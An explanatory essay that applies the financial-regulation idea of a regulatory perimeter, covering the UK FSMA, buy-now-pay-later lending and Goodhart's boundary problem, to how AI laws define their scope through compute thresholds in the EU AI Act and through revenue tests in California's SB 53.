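# The regulatory perimeter: a concept from financial regulation applied to the scope of AI law

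## How financial regulation draws its boundary, and why activity moves outside it

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between the activities or firms that a regime covers and those it does not. The term comes from finance. A bank that takes deposits from the public needs a licence, must hold capital against its loans and is overseen by a supervisor. A company that lends its owners' money may face none of these requirements, even if its loans look much like the bank's. Because compliance costs money, where the boundary falls affects who offers a product and in what form, and firms sometimes restructure to be on the cheaper side.

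Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence since 2023 have similarly had to choose which models and developers to cover. Judging the analogy with finance requires some knowledge of how financial regulation sets its boundary. The United Kingdom is a convenient starting point because its statute defines the boundary in explicit steps and its regulator publishes a regularly updated list of arguments about where the boundary should be.

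### The UK perimeter, step by step

Under the "general prohibition" in section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, only an authorised or exempt person may conduct a regulated activity in the UK or claim to be conducting one. Breaking it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, though a defendant who took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence has a defence. The civil consequence may be worse for a business, because a customer can usually get out of an agreement with an unauthorised firm, recover the money and claim compensation, unless a court thinks it just and equitable to let the agreement stand.

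Under section 22, an activity is regulated if it is of a specified kind, relates to a specified kind of investment (or, for a few activities, to property of any kind), and is carried on by way of business. "Specified" means that the Treasury, the UK finance ministry, has listed the item in an order, chiefly *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001*. The list includes accepting deposits, managing investments and effecting contracts of insurance. The Treasury can therefore move the perimeter by amending the order, without any change to the Act's central sentence. Section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* had the same wording in November 2023 as on the day Parliament passed it, but by then the Treasury had amended the 2001 Order many times.

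The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, publishes a Perimeter Guidance manual, known as PERG, to help people work out whether their activities fall within the regulatory perimeter. According to the FCA's *PERG 1 Introduction to the Perimeter Guidance manual*, the manual gives the regulator's own views and does not bind the courts, but the FCA will treat a person who follows the guidance, in the circumstances it addresses, as having complied. The manual can also lag behind the law. The March 2026 edition, for example, did not yet cover "targeted support", a new form of regulated financial guidance due to begin that April.

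Deposits show how the tests work. A deposit is, roughly, money that one person pays another on terms that the recipient will repay it. A customer who pays a builder in advance has not made a deposit, because the definition leaves out advance payments for goods and services. A loan between close relatives is also excluded. Someone who takes deposits only on particular occasions, and does not hold themselves out as taking them day to day, does not meet the business test.

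That last test is the vaguest. Gough Square Chambers (2021), a set of barristers, points out that neither the Act nor the Order defines "by way of business". The Treasury has adjusted the test for particular activities, so that distributing insurance, for instance, counts only if the distributor does it for remuneration. For other activities, the FCA's *PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities* treats the question as a judgement based on several factors, none likely to be conclusive: how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, its scale, and its proportion to the person's unregulated work. In the FCA's example, a burial society that sells funeral plans to members of its own religious community may do so continuously, extensively and at a surplus and still fall outside the perimeter, provided that it puts the surplus back into funerals and graveyards and the whole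 setting is non-commercial.

An activity can meet all three tests and still not require authorisation. An exclusion makes the activity unregulated in certain circumstances, and anyone who meets its conditions can rely on it. An exemption leaves the activity regulated but lets a particular person carry it on without authorisation, as appointed representatives do when they act under the responsibility of an authorised firm. The general prohibition also covers only activity in the United Kingdom, although the Act extends it to some business that a UK office runs for clients and assets abroad. The FCA sets all of this out as a sequence of questions, and a would-be lender or adviser who finds that an exclusion applies can stop there.

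### Who moves the line

Parliament and the government set the regulatory perimeter, mostly through Treasury orders. The FCA can only recommend changes, which it does in a perimeter report. The March 2026 edition has 29 entries, ranging from trustees and sports betting to general-purpose chatbots. Some cover areas where the FCA wants the law changed, and the rest cover other matters outside its remit that it thinks people misunderstand. The FCA's chief executive discusses the issues with a Treasury minister once a year. According to HM Treasury's (2025) record of the March 2025 meeting, the minister called the decision to regulate an activity "a finely balanced judgement" and cited both consumer protection and the government's wish to reduce burdens on business.

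Most of this perimeter is activity-based, meaning the rules apply to anyone who carries out a particular activity. A retailer that starts selling insurance needs permission to do so, but the FCA still does not regulate its grocery business. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of its size or type, and covers its conduct as a whole. Bank capital requirements are largely entity-based, since they apply to a bank's whole balance sheet rather than to individual products.

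A newer, less sweeping UK regime also starts from the identity of the firm. Since 2023, the Treasury has been able to designate a "critical third party", such as a cloud provider, when so many financial firms depend on it that its failure would threaten the financial system. The provider need not carry on any regulated financial activity. In March 2026 the FCA expected the first designations within twelve months. Firms can avoid activity-based rules by redesigning the activity, and entity-based rules by staying small or moving the business into a separate company.

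### Three cases at the edge

Business lending shows how a deliberately drawn boundary can look odd. The FCA regulates a business loan only if it is under £25,000 and the borrower is a sole trader, a partnership of two or three people, or an unincorporated body. Two shopkeepers with identical shops can each borrow £20,000 from the same lender, but the one who has formed a limited company gets none of the protection. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026), who handles complaints about the regulators, dealt with a case in which a member of the public had tested a lender's website by applying for £100,000 with a declared annual turnover of £1, and received a reply that they might be eligible. The FCA did not uphold the complaint because business lending of that size is not a regulated activity.

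According to the FCA, governments have long wanted commercial lending to stay largely unregulated, and changing that is a matter for ministers. The Lending Standards Board, a voluntary body, used to oversee part of the unregulated market, and it warned that its closure would leave a gap.

For buy-now-pay-later credit, the regulatory boundary did eventually move. The law exempted a narrow product, which the FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026) describes as interest-free credit repayable within 12 months in 12 or fewer instalments. Online lenders built a mass market within that exemption. According to the FCA's *New protections confirmed for Buy Now Pay Later borrowers*, lending grew from £0.06 billion in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024, and 10.9 million adults used it in the year to May 2024. A business can therefore grow this large while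 it fits within an exemption, although the figures do not show how much of the growth the exemption caused, since shoppers also liked the product.

Bringing buy-now, pay-later lending inside the regulatory perimeter took years. The Treasury consulted on draft legislation in early 2023 and on a second draft in October 2024 (HM Treasury, *Regulation of Buy-Now, Pay-Later*, 2024). The amending order followed in 2025, and the FCA published its final rules in February 2026. Regulation began as planned on 15 July 2026 (FCA, *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)*). Agreements made before that day remain exempt, and fifteen lenders that had registered in time could continue operating under temporary permissions.

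The government chose to leave shops that give credit to their own customers outside the new boundary, so a lender might try to use this exemption by buying goods from a merchant and reselling them to the customer on credit. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *UK consumer credit reform and buy-now pay-later regulation* (2025), noted that the government would watch for avoidance through such reseller structures. Under the rules now in force, the FCA treats the credit as regulated if an arrangement with a merchant makes the lender the legal supplier.

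Investment consultants, who advise pension schemes and other large investors on where to put their money, are still outside the perimeter. The FCA referred the sector to the UK's competition authority in 2017, and in 2018 the authority recommended bringing consultants' services under FCA supervision. No legislation followed, and in May 2025 the government announced that it no longer intended to legislate, citing other priorities. The FCA still asked for the change in its March 2026 report. Its chief executive raised it again with the minister on 30 April, though the minutes from HM Treasury (2026) record no reply. An activity can therefore stay outside the perimeter for most of a decade after a competition inquiry and the regulator agree that it belongs inside, because the government does not make time to legislate.

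### Goodhart's boundary problem

Buy-now-pay-later lenders grew up alongside an existing regulatory boundary. *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, by the economist Charles Goodhart (2008), is about how such a boundary affects business on both sides of it. A longer version of the argument is an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report he wrote with Markus Brunnermeier and three other economists.

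The argument is that effective regulation stops firms from doing what they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their return on capital. Returns just outside the boundary then look better, so customers and funds move there. Regulated firms also set up connected operations there to catch the business they are losing. The unregulated sector therefore grows during a boom. A crisis tends to hit that sector first, and frightened creditors move their money back to the protected banks. The unprotected firms then have to sell assets at whatever price they can get, which makes the crisis worse.

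Only rules that constrain firms push activity outside the perimeter. Goodhart acknowledges that some regulation raises profits, either by making customers more confident or by keeping competitors out. In the appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, he offers supervisors a test: if the firms they regulate are not looking for ways around a rule, the rule may be having no effect.

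He then goes through the usual remedies and finds the same difficulty in nearly all of them. One old proposal, "narrow banking", would confine deposit insurance to banks that hold only safe, liquid assets and let every other institution fail. But the narrow banks could not offer competitive interest rates or overdrafts, so most business would grow up outside them, and voters with money elsewhere would demand protection too. Goodhart's own proposal, with Avinash Persaud, was to raise capital requirements in booms and relax them in downturns. He concedes that it would push business out of the banks just when the requirements were tightest.

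The boundary would disappear if everyone were regulated alike or no one were regulated at all. Goodhart thinks regulating everyone alike is incompatible with a market economy and would probably need controls on money leaving the country, and that voters would not accept regulating no one. Cutting the ties between regulated banks and unregulated funds seems more practical, but the funds could then get credit from foreign banks or jointly set up something like a bank of their own.

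He recommends a boundary based on the consequences of failure. Supervisors would identify the institutions whose collapse would seriously disrupt an important market, and let each choose between shrinking its exposure and accepting regulation. He expects most to shrink. He notes that a size limit makes firms cluster just below it, but considers this a benefit here because a small fund can fail without bringing down a market. The weakness is that many small funds can make the same bet at once. He thinks the approach would probably not make much difference.

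Goodhart does not treat the movement of activity outside the boundary as a reason not to regulate. His aim is to stop key institutions from failing, and for that purpose some movement is acceptable or even welcome. When foreign banks financed the Canary Wharf office development in London, British bank regulators were relieved that the loans were not on British banks' books. He also gives an example in which the movement caused trouble, the fringe banks of the early 1970s. Partly because of constraints on the main banks, these lightly controlled lenders financed much of the British property boom, and they collapsed with it in late 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones. Because the authorities had found that they could not let such lenders fail, they extended the boundary to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979.

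### Conduits, and what the migration amounts to

The connected operations that Goodhart had in mind were a large part of what became known as shadow banking, meaning bank-like lending and funding outside banking regulation. Official bodies now prefer the term "non-bank financial intermediation". A typical vehicle before 2008 was the conduit, a separate company that a bank set up to hold loans and other assets. The conduit paid for these assets by selling short-term debt to investors such as money market funds, and replaced that debt with new debt every few weeks or months. To reassure investors, the bank gave a liquidity guarantee, which was a promise to provide the money if new buyers failed to appear.

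Capital rules made conduits attractive to banks. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the international standard of the time, a bank that kept 100 of ordinary business loans on its own balance sheet needed 8 of capital. If it moved those loans to a conduit and backed them with a liquidity guarantee, US rules from 2004 counted only a tenth of the guarantee, so the requirement fell to 0.8. Before 2004, a guarantee of under a year needed no capital. If the loans earned 0.6 a year after all costs, the return would be 7.5 percent on capital of 8 and 75 percent on capital of 0.8.

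*Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that most of the risk stayed with the banks. Such a difference might have been fair if the risk had moved to investors. Banks had used conduits to hold assets worth about $1.3 trillion, and when investors stopped buying the debt in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses. Their guarantees were written so that maturing debt would almost always be repaid before the underlying assets officially defaulted. Banks with less capital also used these guarantees more, as one would expect if the aim was to save capital. The practice, which Goodhart calls "originate and pretend to distribute" in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, is a pure form of regulatory arbitrage because the activity moves without changing in substance.

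Conduits were an extreme case, and the size of the non-bank sector today is a poor guide to how much arbitrage goes on. The December 2025 monitoring report of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put the non-bank share of global financial assets at about 51 percent at the end of 2024. But that share includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds. Many of them work under demanding rules of their own, and people would want pensions and insurance whatever the capital rules for banks. The board's narrower measure, of non-bank activities that may carry bank-like risks, is a fraction of the total. Measuring how much business moves because of regulation requires a case where the rules change for some lenders and not for others.

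Between 1998 and 2007, the UK regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and changed it from time to time. These requirements applied to UK-owned banks and the UK subsidiaries of foreign banks, while UK branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek, 2014) compares how the two groups' lending responded. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement, that bank lent less, and foreign branches competing in the same parts of the market lent more. The branches offset about a third of the reduction, a substantial leak that still left most of the intended effect in place. The total leak was probably larger, because companies that lost a bank loan could also turn to bond markets or non-bank lenders.

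*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, 2018) studies the American mortgage market, where lenders that take no deposits nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. Bank regulation became heavier in several ways after the financial crisis, including higher capital requirements and, for some banks, a tougher supervisor. The paper compares places where local banks were more and less exposed to each change. Banks pulled back from mortgage lending more where the burden was greater, and non-bank lenders filled part of the gap.

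Some of those lenders also had better technology, in particular an almost entirely online mortgage application, and borrowers were willing to pay slightly more for the convenience. The study used a model of the mortgage market to separate the two causes, and attributed roughly 60 percent of the non-banks' growth to regulation and roughly 30 percent to technology. This split depends on the model's assumptions, while the local comparisons do not. Even so, a good part of the growth outside the boundary came from firms offering something that customers preferred.

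## 2023 to 2025: training compute becomes the first boundary for AI models

Governments that wanted to regulate the most powerful AI models first had to define which models those were. Between 2023 and 2025, several did so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

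President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first training-compute threshold to take effect, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. A company training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) had to notify the US government, report how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models of DNA and RNA. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

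### Why compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the choice in detail. Developers can measure compute at little expense, and can estimate it in advance because a large training run requires planning and a reserved supply of chips. The law can therefore apply before the model exists. Companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

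Training compute is also connected with what a model can do. Researchers have repeatedly measured a pattern known as "scaling laws": as developers increase compute, along with data and model size, the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think all-or-nothing scoring causes such jumps. Either way, compute is a better guide to a model's general level of ability than to whether it has a specific dangerous skill.

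Other measures, such as tests of a finished model's abilities or the number of people who use it, are more closely tied to risk, but regulators can only get them after training or release. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as a first filter. Models above the threshold would face notification and testing, and the test results would determine which precautions the developer must keep.

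### The arithmetic

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur while the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur while the training software works out how to correct it.

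Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 times above | 63% of the threshold | 6% of the threshold |
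| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 times above | 3.8 times above | 38% of the threshold |

These are roughly the dimensions of two models in Meta's Llama 3 series, released in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, also estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the larger model and just under 10^25 for the smaller one. Only the larger model exceeded the EU threshold, and neither reached the American one.

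A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At half speed, 10,000 of them would take between ten and eleven weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

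The formula covers pre-training, the long initial run on a mass of text. Heim and Koessler would leave out later training, because it usually added only about 1 percent to the total (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of) and because many companies repeat it on the same model. But under the EU's AI Act, the cumulative figure includes fine-tuning, which is further training to specialise or improve a model, and the generation of synthetic training data.

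The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify what compute counts toward the threshold. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges existing models, it adds up the compute used to build each. Safety testing, failed experiments and the original training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one do not count. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a model estimated to be close to the threshold may actually be on the other side.

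### The layers of the EU regime

The AI Act has two categories of model, and compute plays a somewhat different role in each. The wider category, general-purpose AI models, covers those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition includes no compute threshold, but the Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

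*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the Commission's preliminary figure as 10^22. The Commission explains that some of the small models behind that figure were academic or non-profit research projects, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator, and the legal definition takes precedence over it. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the category because it does only one kind of task, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall within it. Providers of models in this category must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though some of these requirements are relaxed for open-source releases.

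The narrower category, general-purpose models with systemic risk, covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities "that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if more than 10^25 FLOP were used to train it. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished.

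A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving, for example with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that even a model with strong safeguards still carries the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it. Since the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, the argument should become easier each year for a provider whose model is slightly above 10^25.

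The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can change the threshold, or add other benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The UK Treasury has a similar power over the list of regulated activities, though that comparison does not appear in the Commission's guidelines.

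So far the Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act the following month. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, describes those amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national governance.

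Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

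Many companies further train models that others built. The Act has no rule for when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, so the Commission set a threshold. The company normally becomes the provider if its further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, a company would have to train the model on 5.2 trillion new tokens to reach that amount. A company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the original compute, and does not become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

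If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. This lowers the cutoff from 5.2 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion for the 405-billion-parameter model, and from 5 trillion to about 80 billion for the 70-billion-parameter model. A company's duties can therefore depend on how much the original developer has disclosed.

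A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties. These rules don't apply to the original developer, whose later versions count as the same model.

### Does the proxy hold?

Any threshold gives firms an incentive to stay below it. Heim and Koessler respond that, with a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute will generally get a less capable and less risky model. There is therefore less reason to regulate a model that stays below the threshold in this way.

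The argument depends on the training method staying the same, and methods improve quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months. At that rate, a result that needed 10^25 FLOP in June 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, would need about 10^24 in December 2026. Heim and Koessler point out that such progress is gradual and should not be confused with evasion. That is a fair answer to concerns about cheating but a weaker one to concerns about obsolescence, since a factor of ten in thirty months equals the gap between the European and American thresholds.

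Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, warned in a 2024 paper that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler thought her paper raised relevant challenges but neglected the limited role thresholds are meant to play. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, made a more economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argued that developers want to use less compute regardless of the law because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them one more reason. He cited a model from the company Cohere that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

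Ball expected regulators to face two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities without crossing it. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

Whether to lower or raise the compute threshold over time depends on the law's purpose. If a certain level of capability is dangerous whoever has it, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold. If the aim is to examine new capabilities where they first appear, so that society has time to prepare before they spread, the threshold should rise with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it in either direction. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities follows the most advanced models, but its compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

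In a later paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) raises a different objection. Since late 2024, developers have built "reasoning" models by putting a pre-trained model through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it practises problems and its successes shape further training. Ball writes that this development caught many thresholds "flat-footed" and that they would have missed models plainly at the frontier.

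This objection is only partly right for the EU threshold, because the cumulative count includes later training. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, as probably above 10^25, because OpenAI probably built them on a large base model. Epoch thinks the "mini" versions were probably below it. The objection is stronger against counting pre-training alone, as Heim and Koessler recommend. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the compute.

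Reasoning models also do much of their work when someone uses them, generating long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. No definition of training compute includes this work. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed compute from a model's test scores, but it declined to do so for reasoning models because the usual relationship between scores and compute might not hold. Its *Data Insights* for November 2026 include an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity overall. The thresholds do not count this fast-growing use of computation, though the figures do not measure how much capability it adds.

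### How many models are above the thresholds

According to The Stack, a technology news site, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be, when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out 22 more. Only two of the 33 have central estimates above 10^26 FLOP. They are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

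Ball's prediction that a frontier threshold would soon cover much more than the frontier looks partly right. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was the most advanced public model when it came out in March 2023. Little more than two years later, 33 models had passed the threshold, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months. But the 33 models came from about a dozen developers, nearly all large or very well funded, so the threshold had not reached ordinary startups by mid-2025.

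Leading developers have not cut back on computing to save money, either. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing, for both training and running models, rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Leading companies appear to spend their savings from efficiency on building larger models. Models that fall below a fixed threshold are more likely to come from followers, which reproduce the previous year's capabilities at a lower price.

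The counts also suggest that outsiders may find it hard to check compute. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. It also tested its method of estimating compute from performance scores, using models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator that can demand records from developers and cloud companies should get much more accurate figures, but the public cannot tell from a model's performance alone which rules apply to it.

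### A FLOP count beside a capital ratio

Ball himself draws a comparison with finance. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform that followed the 2008 crisis, puts heavier rules on larger banks. He concedes that this distorts incentives, but notes that companies generally want to grow, which counters the incentive to stay below a size threshold. A compute threshold reinforces the incentive companies already have to cut costs by using less compute.

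Bank capital rules offer another comparison, though Ball does not make it. Capital ratios and FLOP counts are both proxies for danger, and both can improve while the danger stays the same. Conduits cut banks' capital requirements but left the banks with most of the risk. Similarly, an efficient training method can lower a model's FLOP count without reducing its capability. But banks used conduits largely to lower their capital requirements, whereas developers would want efficient training even without a law, because it saves money.

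Goodhart's boundary problem is hard to measure for the EU's compute threshold. The studies of bank lending relied on rules that changed for only some lenders, but the EU threshold applies to every developer that sells in the EU. A count of models also can't show whether developers used less compute to avoid the rules or to save money.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating the number. Ball proposes regulating the company that builds the models instead of the model, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a future model might learn continuously. He considers the company a concept "unlikely to go out of fashion so rapidly".

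## 2025 to 2026: laws add the size of the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) develops the idea of regulating the company into a detailed proposal. The law would apply to a company once it spends enough on AI development, whatever the technical properties of its models. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar, and Ball has since worked for the White House's science policy office and for OpenAI.

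They argue in part that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability, and they expect it to become harder to count. Training runs fail and restart, and a future model might keep learning while people use it, so each law has to specify which compute to count. If American states decide this differently, the same model could be above a 10^26 threshold in one state and below it in another.

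They also think rules written for one model at a time would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A thief might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also own one very capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it. The two models could be fairly safe separately but much less safe together.

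Ball and Ramakrishnan also do not want to regulate frontier AI mainly by its uses, because the user of a model can do little about a fault that arose in training, and rules on use can reach very widely. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

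They make the comparison with finance themselves, arguing that much American regulation of financial services and insurance applies to the firm because the products change quickly, whereas regulators approve medicines one at a time. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes the drug riskier, but a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, because its safety depends on the developer monitoring it continuously.

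The UK perimeter is based mostly on a firm's activities, and the firm's size or type mainly affects which further rules it faces. The UK rules are therefore a better precedent for putting heavier duties on large developers than for using size alone to decide who is covered. The UK's critical third party regime is closer to a size test, since it starts from how much other firms depend on a provider.

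As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law would cover a new company with wealthy investors before it earned anything. They also discuss a mixed design, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings the developer's wider AI operations under the law. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, and American states have since chosen something close to it.

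A company might split its spending among several legal entities to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation. They add that such splitting would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

They are more concerned about the objection that a smaller company could build a dangerous model. If the ability to help design a biological weapon became cheap to develop, models well behind the frontier could have it. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own regime. This is a good defence of regulating large companies, but it leaves small ones uncovered, and they admit they have no very good answer for those. They doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work, and favour heavy investment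 in protecting critical infrastructure.

### California: a compute threshold and a revenue threshold

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses the same compute threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in how much it requires of the developers it covers.

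The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The developer must itself have used that much compute or intend to, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not qualify.

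A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control. All their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than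 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments. Only large frontier developers face the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under that provision, although its employees can sue over retaliation.

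The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to the bill to spare smaller start-ups, and later amendments raised the threshold to $500 million. Those amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. According to the committee's analysis, this change and others were meant to address opponents' concerns. Business groups opposed the bill or wanted further amendments, while Anthropic supported it.

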